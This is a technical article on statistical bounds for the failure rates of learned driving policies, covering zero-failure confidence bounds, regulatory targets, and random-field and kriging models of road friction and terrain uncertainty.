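# Certifying failure-rate bounds for learned driving policies in uncertain environments

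## What a failure-rate bound claims

A learned driving policy is a rule that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers fit the rule to recorded driving or train it in simulation rather than writing it by hand. They must then show a regulator, an insurer or their own management that it is safe enough for public roads. No policy avoids every accident, so they need to show how often theirs fails. A finite test cannot determine that rate exactly, but it can support a claim that the rate is at most a certain figure in specified conditions. This figure is an upper confidence bound, calculated by a method that gives too low a figure in at most a stated share of cases. A certificate consists of the bound and the conditions and assumptions under which it holds.

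### Why the design does not settle the matter

Engineers can often infer how an older machine will behave from its design drawings. A beam that carries ten tonnes also carries five, so a few tests near its maximum load cover all lighter loads. A learned policy consists largely of fitted numbers, and no inspector can identify which ones make the vehicle slow down for standing water.

Passing tests near the limit does not by itself show that a driving policy will pass easier ones. A vehicle that brakes correctly for a pedestrian at 60 km/h may mishandle the same pedestrian at 40 km/h. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) name two properties that testers usually assume. An autopilot is rational if passing a hard test implies passing easier ones, and determinate if passing a manoeuvre from some starting state implies passing it from every intermediate state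 along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. Eight systems are a small sample, and a commercial fleet may do better, but the result is enough that a developer should show that the inference from hard cases to easy ones holds for the system in question before relying on it.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the outset, which would greatly simplify testing. For a policy without those properties, the practical approach is to sample the conditions it will meet and count its failures.

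### Estimates, bounds and two kinds of uncertainty

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example in which a vehicle meets 500 scenarios on the road and has 17 near misses. The estimated probability of a near miss is 17/500, or 3.4%. Another 500 scenarios would have given a different estimate, and roughly half of all such estimates fall below the true probability, so an estimate makes a poor guarantee. An upper confidence bound adds a margin to allow for this chance variation. The 95% upper confidence bound for these data is about 5%. The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the bound. If many testers repeated the whole test and computed a bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true probability.

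A failure-rate bound involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in the world, which the failure probability measures. Whether a drive meets a slippery patch and a stopped lorry in the same place would vary from drive to drive even if engineers knew everything about the policy and the statistics of the weather. The second is ignorance of the failure probability, because testers have observed only a limited number of drives. More testing reduces this ignorance but does not change the probability. A policy that fails once in a hundred drives will still do so after a million test drives. The confidence level covers only the ignorance that comes from limited sampling, and gives no protection if the testers sampled the wrong roads.

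### The bound after a test without failures

Good policies seldom fail in testing, so the most important case is a test with no failures. The estimated failure rate is then zero, which is not credible. The upper bound on the rate takes only a few lines to derive.

Let p be the true probability that a run fails. Suppose that the testers make n runs, that the runs are independent, and that p is the same in each. Zhao and colleagues give the likelihood of k failures in a sequence of t such runs as θ^k (1 − θ)^(t − k), where θ is the failure probability. Setting k to zero, and writing p for θ and n for t, gives the probability of a spotless test:

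(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a spotless test becomes. Now choose a small number δ, the risk of error that the reader of the certificate will accept. The largest p that would still produce a spotless test with probability δ solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

p_upper = 1 − δ^(1/n)

The confidence level is correct because a test with no failures has probability below δ whenever the true failure rate p is above p_upper. A tester who issues this certificate only after a test with no failures will therefore issue a false one in less than a fraction δ of repeated tests, whatever the value of p.

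For large n, the bound is close to −ln δ / n, because δ^(1/n) equals exp(ln δ / n) and exp(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and −ln δ is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Runs without failure | Bound at 95% confidence | Approximation 3/n | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.459% |
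| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.03% | 0.0460% |

A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a thousand needs 2,995 runs without a failure. A bound ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy and its failure probability stay the same throughout testing. A thousand passes along one street during one shower are far from independent, and dependent tests require a different calculation. If engineers repair the policy after a failure, the earlier successful runs are evidence about the old policy, not the repaired one. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates and changing environments both break the assumption of a constant failure probability, but add that the simple model can still be a useful approximation.

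Unlike 95% confidence, a 95% probability that p lies below the bound requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed about p before the test. With a flat prior, the Bayesian bound after n runs without failure is 1 − δ^(1/(n + 1)), which hardly differs from the formula above. A prior that favours small values of p lowers the bound, but its justification is then open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues describe a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only partial prior beliefs and accepts the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

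### The choices that fix the claim

A failure-rate bound of "at most 0.3%" means nothing until the parties agree on what counts as a failure, how to measure the amount of driving, where and when the vehicle drives, and how low the bound must be.

A failure-rate bound must specify which event counts as a failure. Zhao and colleagues use "failure" as a general term that an assessor may define as a crash, a death, a near miss or a human takeover. The rates of these events can differ by orders of magnitude, so a bound on one is not a bound on another. The legal meaning of "failure" can be narrower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, reserves the term for cases where a fault stops a component or system from behaving as intended. A vehicle without a fault that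 slides on a wet road has not failed in that sense. The regulation covers the slide under "operational safety", which deals with hazards from fog, rain or missed detections when there is no fault. The slide still counts towards a failure-rate bound if the bound's definition of failure includes it.

The definition also has to be fair to the policy. Li and colleagues warn against false rejection, in which testers create a situation that no vehicle with the same brakes could survive, and false acceptance, in which the test is so loose that passing it shows little. Their example of a loose test is a green light that the vehicle can pass without changing speed, because the tester cannot tell careful driving from reckless driving there.

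The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which a system is meant to drive itself. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as precipitation, fog, light and road category. The domain alone does not determine a failure probability, because it lists conditions without their frequencies. Zhao and colleagues therefore add an operational distribution, which gives the frequency of each concrete scenario in use, and define the probability of failure per scenario as the total probability of the scenarios in which the vehicle fails. Suppose a policy fails in one in 10,000 dry scenarios and one in 100 wet ones. In a town where 5% of scenarios are wet, it fails in about 0.06% of all scenarios. In a town where 30% are wet, it fails in about 0.31%, roughly five times as many, even though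 the software and the operational design domain are the same.

The last two parts of the claim are the target rate and the confidence level. Setting the target means judging how much harm is acceptable, while setting the confidence level means judging how often a certifying body may be wrong when it declares that a policy has met the target. A strict target can therefore provide less assurance than it appears to if the confidence level is low.

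### Counting by the mile or by the scenario

The industry uses two units of exposure, and they do not convert cleanly. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a probability, which runs from 0 to 1, from a rate, which counts events per mile or per hour and can exceed 1, as when a prototype needs three human takeovers per mile. Probabilities go with a model in which each run either fails or does not, like the one used above. Rates usually go with a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate λ over a continuous exposure T. The clean-test bound has the same form in the Poisson model. The probability of no event is exp(−λT), and setting this equal to δ gives λ_upper = −ln δ / T, or about 3/T at 95% confidence.

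Converting a per-scenario failure rate to a per-mile rate requires the number of scenarios in a mile. If a mile contains r scenarios and each fails with probability θ, the expected number of failures per mile is rθ, and the probability of at least one failure is at most rθ, whether or not the scenarios are independent. With eight scenarios per mile and θ at one in 10,000, the vehicle averages 8 failures in 10,000 miles. The weak point is r, because it depends on how a company divides driving into scenarios. Cutting the same drive into twice as many scenarios roughly halves the failure probability per scenario without making anyone safer. Per-scenario figures from two companies are therefore comparable only if both divide driving in the same way. Miles are harder to redefine, but per-mile figures can also hide differences, since a vehicle meets very different conditions on a motorway and in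 a city centre.

There is also a practical dispute over whether mile-based or scenario-based testing does more good. In mile-based testing, the vehicle encounters situations as they arise in traffic. Scenario-based testing divides the domain into classes, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, and engineers deliberately create cases in each, usually the risky ones. Its supporters argue that driving thousands of uneventful miles is wasteful. Zhao and colleagues ask what happens when engineers test a vehicle, fix the problems they find, and then put it on the road.

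In the simplest model, the policy has one fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of everyday scenarios. The fault goes undetected through t scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure probability after fixing the fault if it is found is q(1 − q)^t. Scenario-based testing instead runs t_i tests in class i, each with probability d_i of exposing the fault, and the expected failure probability is then q multiplied by the product of (1 − d_i)^(t_i) over all classes. For given numbers of tests, which method leaves the lower expected failure probability depends on where the fault lies.

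For example, if q is one in 10,000 and the testers run 1,000 tests, mile-based testing leaves about 90% of the original risk. The scenario-based method spreads those tests evenly over 100 classes, so each class gets ten. If the fault belongs to a class that makes up only 0.1% of traffic, each test in that class exposes it with probability 0.1, and the ten tests leave about 35% of the risk. If the class makes up 20% of traffic, each test in it exposes the fault with probability 0.0005, and scenario-based testing leaves 99.5% of the risk, because the testers ran the other 990 tests in classes without the fault. The two methods leave about the same risk when the class's share of traffic equals one divided by the number of classes.

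Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method always outperforms the other. Their model assumes a single fault and a perfect repair that introduces no new ones, so it doesn't establish how often each method does better in practice. Their work does undercut common claims of success based on the number of faults found. They cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing a hundred of them would barely change the failure rate.

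Finding faults is a different task from bounding the rate of failures that remain. Ordinary driving has an advantage for bounding the rate because it roughly samples the operational distribution. Scenario tests can also yield a failure probability, but covering every class in the catalogue is not enough. The testers also need to know how common each class is in traffic and weight the results accordingly.

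### What the law asks for

Of the legal texts, the EU regulation comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It requires that a fully automated vehicle be free of unreasonable risk, defined as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". The manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria", taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", which "could be considered" when a system enters the market. The manufacturer "may use other metrics and method" if it can still demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk.

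The figure is thus a suggestion, and the footnote gives no confidence level for it, although the form that a manufacturer files includes an entry for "Uncertainty of the results". At 95% confidence, the clean-test bound would require some 30 million hours of driving without a death. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left the clause and its footnote unchanged. The amendment mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, where the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path, and where the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. This collision requirement covers listed situations, so a vehicle can meet it in every test while its failure probability in daily use remains unknown.

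The United Nations has chosen a comparison with human drivers. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle standards approved a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both apply from Level 3 of the SAE scale upwards. At Level 3, a driver may take hands and eyes off the task in some situations but must resume control in others. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told governments that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

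The central principle of the draft regulation is freedom from unreasonable risk, with safety at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). To argue that they meet it, manufacturers present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no single bright-line performance metric in the draft technical regulation. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group likewise explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

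How to show that a system matches a competent and careful driver is still under discussion. Under the proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach would be presumed better. The United Kingdom's own wording, submitted on 31 May 2026 and recorded in the same document, mentions approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour.

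The US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comment on the draft UN technical regulation to help form the government's position. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* concerns research into how 81 existing federal vehicle standards apply to new designs, including automated ones. In another notice, NHTSA (2026) sought to renew and streamline the requirement to report incidents involving automated driving and driver assistance. Incident reports provide the numerator of a failure rate, but calculating the rate also requires the number of miles driven.

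In Europe and under the UN texts, then, the manufacturer has to choose the failure event, the exposure and the target, and defend the choice. A careful driver is a difficult benchmark because accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The careful driver's rate must therefore be below the average, but no accident table directly shows by how much. Those statistics are also reported per mile or per hour, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an acceptable failure probability per scenario can be derived from them.

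### A wet road as a worked example

A small case makes these choices concrete. A vehicle drives 2 km of wet, level road at a steady 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and its sensors pick out obstacles at a distance of 40 m. To stop from speed v within a distance s, it needs a deceleration of v²/(2s), here 196/80, or 2.45 m/s². The tyres can deliver at most the friction coefficient of the road multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, g. The friction that a stop needs is therefore

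v²/(2gs) = 196/(2 × 9.81 × 40) ≈ 0.25

The calculation leaves out the short delay between seeing and braking; including it would raise the friction needed to stop. The friction available at any one point on the road is Gaussian, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Failure means that the available friction somewhere on the route is less than a stop requires.

This failure event is a shortage of friction, not a collision. A trip counts as a failure even if no obstacle appears at the slippery spot, so failures are more frequent than the crashes they could lead to. The event is easy to score in simulation, where the friction of the whole route is known, but on a real road somebody would have to measure it. Counting it against the policy is fair because the policy chooses the speed, and at 10 m/s a stop within 40 m needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.13. The exposure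 is one 2 km trip lasting 143 seconds. The domain is this road in this kind of weather. The example treats the mean and standard deviation as known, so for now all the uncertainty comes from chance rather than lack of knowledge.

This event is far removed from a legal target set in deaths per hour. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows about four deaths per billion trips of 143 seconds. If one trip in a thousand met a shortage of friction, the vehicle would stay within that limit only if no more than about four in a million of those trips ended in a death. Supporting that claim would require evidence about how often obstacles appear and how severe the impacts are. The calculation would also have to leave room for every other cause of death, since the European figure is an aggregate.

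The example also shows that fixed test criteria can assume more friction than a road provides. For road users who cut in, the EU regulation determines which collisions a vehicle must avoid by assuming that most vehicles can brake at 6 m/s², and it applies the result "independently of environmental conditions". Braking that hard on a level road requires a friction coefficient of about 0.61, which fewer than one in ten points on this wet road provide.

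At any single point, the required friction of 0.25 is 3.125 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability that the road provides less is about 0.0009. A trip crosses many points, so its failure probability also depends on how closely friction at one place is related to friction nearby. That probability would still be about 0.0009 if friction were the same along the whole route in any given shower, but far higher if friction varied independently from one metre to the next. A random field describes this relationship by modelling friction as a quantity that is uncertain at every point of a map.

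## Modelling conditions that are correlated across space

Simulating a trip on the wet road requires friction values along the whole route. The simplest method is to draw each value independently, but the estimated failure rate then depends more on the grid spacing than on the road. With one draw per metre, the 2 km route has 2,000 independent chances of a friction below 0.25, and about 83% of trips fail. With one draw every 10 cm, it has 20,000 chances, and practically every trip fails.

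Assuming that friction varies independently from point to point can also make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a stop fails when the average friction over its 40 m is too low. Independent variations largely cancel over that distance, so the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.013. The failure threshold would then lie about 20 standard deviations below the mean, and the estimated probability of failure would be almost zero.

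Real friction varies in patches because water collects in ruts and hollows, traffic polishes the approach to a junction, and a shower or a fog bank covers many streets at once. Off the road the patches can be small, since soil strength, moisture and texture can change within a few metres, as Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*. Slope cannot jump at random from one metre to the next, because it is the gradient of a mostly continuous surface.

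Conditions also depend on one another. Heavy rain lowers friction and shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles. If that distance drops from 40 m to 30 m in the worked example, the vehicle needs a friction coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.25 to stop in time, and the chance that friction at a given point is too low rises from 0.09% to 1.8%. A simulator that samples friction and visibility independently will produce too few trips in which both are poor.

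### Mean, covariance and correlation length

In the random field for the wet road, write μ(x) for the friction at point x. The mean function m(x) is the expected friction there, and the covariance function expresses how the departures from the mean at two points go together:

C(x, x′) = E[(μ(x) − m(x)) (μ(x′) − m(x′))]

When x and x′ coincide, this is the variance at that point. In a Gaussian field, the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, so the mean and covariance functions determine all of these distributions. A Gaussian field can only approximate friction, because friction cannot be negative. On the wet road, zero lies more than six standard deviations below the mean, so negative values are too unlikely to matter. Whether real friction has a Gaussian tail near 0.25 matters much more, and checking this requires a great many low readings.

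A common choice of covariance is the squared exponential, which depends only on the distance h between the points:

C(h) = s² exp(−h² / (2L²))

Here s is the standard deviation, 0.08 on the wet road, and L is the correlation length. Dividing by s² gives the correlation.

| Distance between points | Correlation, L = 10 m | Correlation, L = 50 m | Correlation, L = 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
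| 50 m | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 100 m | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 200 m | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The correlation length L sets the size of the patches, and therefore how many more or less separate patches a trip crosses. It does not affect the chance of low friction at a single point. The worked example will use an assumed L = 50 m, a distance the vehicle covers in about three and a half seconds.

Some papers leave out the 2 in the exponent, so their "correlation length of 50 m" corresponds to about 35 m in the formula above. A certificate should therefore state the formula along with the length. The squared exponential makes friction vary very smoothly, while an exponential covariance, s² exp(−h/L), gives a continuous but jagged field with many more small dips.

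### From measurements to whole maps

Suppose a survey team measures friction every 200 m along the route, which gives eleven readings. The team first needs to estimate how quickly the readings diverge with distance, usually with a variogram, which Georges Matheron made central to geostatistics in the 1960s. For each distance h, the team takes all pairs of readings about h apart and computes half their average squared difference. In a stationary field, one with the same statistics everywhere, this quantity estimates s² − C(h). It rises with h and levels off near s² once h reaches two or three correlation lengths. If it does not fall towards zero at short distances, the remainder comes from instrument error or from variation on a scale finer than the sample spacing.

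Eleven readings 200 m apart cannot identify the correlation length L. Any L below about 80 m gives neighbouring readings a correlation under 5%, so the data look much the same whether L is 10 m or 70 m. The variogram is then flat from its first point and the likelihood hardly changes over a wide range of L, but software will still print a best estimate. The remedy is to take some readings close together, say 5, 10 and 20 m apart, instead of spacing all of them evenly.

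A survey can also be too short. If L were 1 km, a 2 km road would contain only about two patches, and the variogram would still be rising at the longest distance it covers. A steady trend in the mean also makes the variogram keep rising. Sampling the same road more densely is of limited help, because Hao Zhang proved in 2004 that, for a widely used family of covariances that includes the exponential, ever denser readings from one fixed region determine a combination of variance and correlation length but not either one separately.

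The next step is to choose the form of the covariance, which can be checked with leave-one-out prediction. This method removes each reading in turn, predicts it from the others, and divides the error by the model's standard deviation for that prediction. These scaled errors should have a standard deviation near 1. A value of 2 means that the model is overconfident, often because the covariance is too smooth. Smooth covariances also cause numerical problems when two readings come from almost the same location, because the matrix that the next step inverts becomes nearly singular.

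That step conditions the field on the readings. Geostatisticians call it kriging, after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige, and machine-learning researchers know essentially the same calculation as Gaussian-process regression. Let y be the column of readings and **m** the column of means at the measured points. Let K be the matrix of covariances between those points, k the column of covariances between them and a new point x, and N the diagonal matrix of measurement-error variances. Given the readings, friction at x has

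mean = m(x) + kᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ (y − **m**)

variance = C(x, x) − kᵀ (K + N)⁻¹ k

Suppose a single exact reading gives a friction of 0.34, which is 0.16 below the mean. Fifty metres further on, where the correlation is 0.61, the expected friction is 0.5 − 0.61 × 0.16, or about 0.40, and the standard deviation falls from 0.08 to 0.064. The chance that friction there is below 0.25 rises from 0.09% to 0.8%. At 150 m the reading makes almost no difference.

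The variance formula uses the positions of the readings but not their values. It also treats s and L as exact, so the stated uncertainty does not account for an error in L. A more common mistake is to treat the map of conditional means as the actual road conditions. Far from any reading, that map returns to 0.5, so a policy driving on it meets slippery spots only where the survey found some. Real roads also have slippery spots between the readings, and a test needs whole maps that include them.

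One way to draw such maps is the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which writes the field as its mean plus a sum of fixed shapes with random weights:

μ(x) = m(x) + Σ √λᵢ φᵢ(x) ξᵢ

The φᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of the covariance. For a Gaussian field, the ξᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each set of values for the ξᵢ gives one complete road. Applying the expansion to the conditional covariance gives roads that agree with every reading, up to measurement error, and vary elsewhere.

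In practice the sum must be truncated. For a 2 km road with L = 50 m, about 25 terms capture 95% of the variance and about 33 capture 99%. Stopping at 95% narrows the distribution and cuts the probability of a friction below 0.25 at a typical point by about a quarter. This error can be detected because the variance across the drawn maps falls below s². A shorter correlation length needs more terms, about 250 for 95% of the variance if L is 5 m.

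Other conditional simulation methods work for large areas. The International Society for Terrain-Vehicle Systems' *Publication news* summarises a study that refined a 26 by 40 km elevation map from a 30 m to a 20 m grid and examined how many random versions of the map are needed to represent the variability. The whole process took less than half an hour for four million points, so computing time is no longer a good reason to test on a single averaged map.

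### Fields whose statistics change from place to place

A stationary field has one mean, one variance and one correlation length, and few roads fit that description. Suppose 1,800 m of the worked route is newer asphalt with a mean friction of 0.52 and the remaining 200 m is worn asphalt with a mean of 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.053 on each. Pooled over the route, friction still has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.08, as before. But the chance of a friction below 0.25 is about 9% at a point on the worn stretch and negligible elsewhere, which averages to 0.9% over the route. The stationary Gaussian model gives 0.09%, which is too low by a factor of about ten on average and about a hundred on the worn stretch, where the vehicle is most likely to fail.

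The usual fix is to let the mean depend on a feature that engineers can map, such as road surface or land cover, and to model the residuals as a random field. The variance can depend on location in the same way. Replacing s² with s(x)s(x′) gives a valid covariance, which suits a road where puddles make friction vary more in the hollows than on the crests.

A changing correlation length needs more care. Substituting a local L(x) into the squared exponential can produce a formula that is no longer a covariance at all, and the symptom is a negative variance for some weighted sum of points. Mark Gibbs gave a valid form in his 1997 doctoral thesis. Along a road it is

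C(x, x′) = s² √(2L(x)L(x′) / (L(x)² + L(x′)²)) exp(−(x − x′)² / (L(x)² + L(x′)²))

The kernel reduces to the ordinary squared exponential when the length scales are equal. But the engineer must estimate a whole function L(x) from data that may barely have been enough to estimate a single length scale.

Abrupt boundaries, such as the joint between asphalt and a steel bridge deck, need a separate field on each side. A single field with a smooth covariance would extrapolate high friction readings from the asphalt to the bridge, overestimating friction where the vehicle arrives at full speed. If the boundary's position is uncertain, as with the edge of an icy patch, each simulated map needs its own random draw of that position.

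### Why one survey cannot prove stationarity

A map of one region is a single draw from the field, however many readings it contains. Suppose the surveyed friction declines steadily from 0.55 at one end of the road to 0.45 at the other. The mean may fall along the road, or the field may be stationary with a correlation length of several kilometres, and the survey may have caught part of one slow fluctuation. Both explanations fit the readings, but under the first every simulated road declines in the same direction, while under the second about half rise.

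An analyst can fit a variogram to a single map only by treating distant parts of it as repeated trials. This assumes that the statistics are the same everywhere, so the fitted variogram cannot prove that they are. A survey can give evidence against a particular stationary model, for instance if the variance differs between two halves of the road by far more than the model allows. If a test finds no such difference, the statistics may still vary in ways these data did not reveal.

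Measuring the same road in ten showers separates fixed conditions, such as worn asphalt, from those that change with each shower, such as water depth. Measuring other roads shows how much the fixed conditions vary between places. A certificate for one bus route mainly requires repeated measurements of that route, while one for a whole city also requires measurements of different roads.

### Stochastic mobility maps

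NATO planners use maps that show how fast a particular vehicle can cross each part of a region and which areas it cannot cross. The established model behind these maps uses one nominal value for each property of the ground. In *Next-Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model (NG-NRMM) Development*, Balling, Bradbury and colleagues (2020) warn that such a map may be only about 50% reliable. They describe a replacement that uses distributions of slope and soil properties to give, for each place, a speed that the vehicle can reach with a stated probability.

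Their demonstration area was around Monterey in California, where the elevation data have a stated accuracy of ±16 m at 90% confidence. They turn this into a normal distribution for each cell, generate random versions of the elevation map, and compute the slope from each. The slopes depend heavily on the correlation between errors in neighbouring cells, which the stated accuracy does not give. An accuracy of ±16 m means a standard deviation of about 9.7 m. If the errors in cells 30 m apart were independent, the gradient between two neighbours would have a standard deviation of 0.46, equivalent to a slope of about 25 degrees, and flat farmland would appear hilly. With a correlation of 0.99 between the errors, the equivalent slope falls to under 3 degrees.

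The soil data were much sparser. For cohesion and friction angle, Balling and colleagues took minimum and maximum values from a reference website and assumed that they enclosed 99% of a normal distribution. Where the site gave a single value, they based a range on similar soils. For bulk density, they had too few measurements to fit a distribution. They acknowledge that accurate distributions would require more data. Such ranges also do not give a correlation length, so one cannot tell from them whether a field of sandy soil is soft throughout or only in scattered patches.

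The report recommends dividing a region whose ground statistics vary into subregions small enough to treat as stationary. Its software then chooses among 21 models, which combine three kinds of trend with seven correlation functions. Smaller subregions make stationarity more plausible but leave fewer readings for estimating each correlation length.

The framework also uses kriging to avoid running the vehicle simulation at every place on the map. According to the 2018 slides *Stochastic Mobility Framework for Next Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model*, each batch of detailed simulations took five to seven days on a US Army supercomputer. The engineers therefore ran the simulation for selected combinations of slope, bulk density, soil cohesion and soil friction, and interpolated the vehicle's speed between them. This saves time, but *Probability of Mobility for Mission Planning of Autonomous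 Ground Vehicles*, the Automotive Research Center's summary of a project that ran from 2019 to 2021, notes that replacing the simulation with a kriging model does not reduce the uncertainty about terrain and vehicle physics.

Balling and colleagues also argue that the error of interpolating between elevation points, which an earlier NATO effort had included in the probability, belongs in a separate confidence measure and not in the reliability itself, because more measurement could reduce it. This matches the separation between chance and ignorance in a failure-rate bound, which matters in practice. Suppose that a vehicle fails on 1% of simulated maps. If each trip meets freshly arranged puddles, about one trip in a hundred fails. If the maps differ only in where an unmeasured soft spot lies, the vehicle may fail on every trip along one route and on none along the other 99, and the 1% average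 would then understate the risk to an operator who runs only that route.

A mobility map gives a probability for each cell, but not the probability of getting through a sequence of cells, which also depends on how the cells vary together.

### Friction and traction estimated from the vehicle

A vehicle can also update its estimate of road friction while driving. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (Svensson and Törngren, 2021) combines estimates from a forward camera and from the tyres. The camera classifies the surface up to 50 m ahead as dry, wet, or snow and ice, but each class covers a wide range of friction values. The tyre estimates are accurate to about 0.025 in the friction coefficient, but they describe only the road under the vehicle and are available only when the tyres use more than half of the available grip.

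The method models friction along the road as a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential covariance and a prior 95% range of 0.1 to 1.0. It treats the camera and tyre estimates as measurements with different error margins, conditions the process on them, and passes the lower edge of the resulting 95% band to the motion planner. In one simulated test, the vehicle approached a right-angle bend at 12 m/s as friction dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. With tyre estimates alone, it kept planning for 0.8 because driving straight had produced no new estimate, and it slid into the opposing lane. With the combined estimate, it moved to the outside of its lane, slowed slightly and stayed in the lane.

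The simulation imitated a camera by assigning the surface class from the true friction. A value between 0.4 and 0.6 always counted as wet, and anything lower as snow or ice. On the worked example's road, about one point in ten is wet but has a friction below 0.4, so a real camera would probably report "wet" and overstate the grip there. Camera errors also tend to persist for many metres. If the regression treats the errors at successive points as independent, as the standard form does, a long run of wrong readings will produce a wrong estimate with too little uncertainty.

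Learned maps can relax the Gaussian assumption. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) trains a network on a robot's own driving to predict traction, the ratio of the speed achieved to the speed commanded. The network predicts a probability for each of several traction intervals, so the distribution can have two peaks. This is useful because similar-looking vegetation can give good traction in one place and poor traction in another, and an average would describe neither. The system also measures how similar terrain is to its training data, and the planner avoids terrain that falls below a threshold. However, a distribution for each patch does not specify how traction in one patch depends on traction in another. Two similar-looking patches ten metres apart may cover the same mud, so sampling their traction independently would repeat the mistake of drawing new conditions at every metre.

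Some simulations use an artificial field instead of one fitted to data. Naik and colleagues let each soil parameter vary by up to 20% from its nominal value and compute the deepest wheel sinkage within those limits. They create patches of soft and firm soil with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for generating smooth random textures, and treat elevation as exact. This is a reasonable way to test a safety monitor, but it cannot support a failure rate for real ground, because a programmer chose the size of the patches and the 20% limits have no probabilities attached.

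### Terrain hidden from the sensors

On rough ground, a ridge or a rock can hide the surface behind it. Several surfaces may then fit the visible points equally well but differ greatly in the hidden area. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (Manoharan, Mundane and colleagues, 2026) represents the ground as a weighted sum of fixed wave shapes, much like a truncated Karhunen–Loève expansion. The visible points determine some weights tightly and others loosely, and the curvature of the fitting error at its minimum shows which weights are uncertain. The method carries this uncertainty through a model of the vehicle's four wheel contacts to the predicted roll and pitch. A small hidden area under one wheel can therefore add more uncertainty to the prediction than a large one off to the side.

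In simulation, the planner failed in 18.9% of runs. It failed in 34.4% when the researchers removed the uncertainty terms, which is the clearest evidence that those terms help. Two earlier planners failed in 46.1% and 41.7% of runs. The second used a Gaussian process and ruled out any cell whose elevation was too uncertain, regardless of where the wheels would stand. Manoharan and colleagues use their uncertainty estimate as an adjustable penalty and do not claim that it is a calibrated probability.

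The test comprised 180 runs, 30 on each of six synthetic terrains. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 24% on the failure probability. But the runs sample only six terrains, so a bound meant to cover a new terrain would have to be higher.

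## Computing the probability of failure along a route

Computing a failure probability from a random friction field requires a rule that identifies the roads on which the vehicle fails and a way to add up their probability. Structural engineers had worked out most of the mathematics by the 1980s. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) calls their first-order and second-order methods perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes.

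### The limit state and the reliability index

A limit-state function G converts the uncertain conditions into a safety margin. The margin is positive when the vehicle copes and negative when it fails, and the conditions where G is zero form the failure boundary. At a single point on the wet road, the margin is the available friction minus the friction that a stop needs:

G = μ − 0.25

In 1969 Cornell defined the reliability index b as the mean of the margin divided by its standard deviation. Here b = 0.25/0.08 = 3.125. Because friction is Gaussian and G is linear in it, the failure probability is Φ(−3.125), or about 0.0009, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

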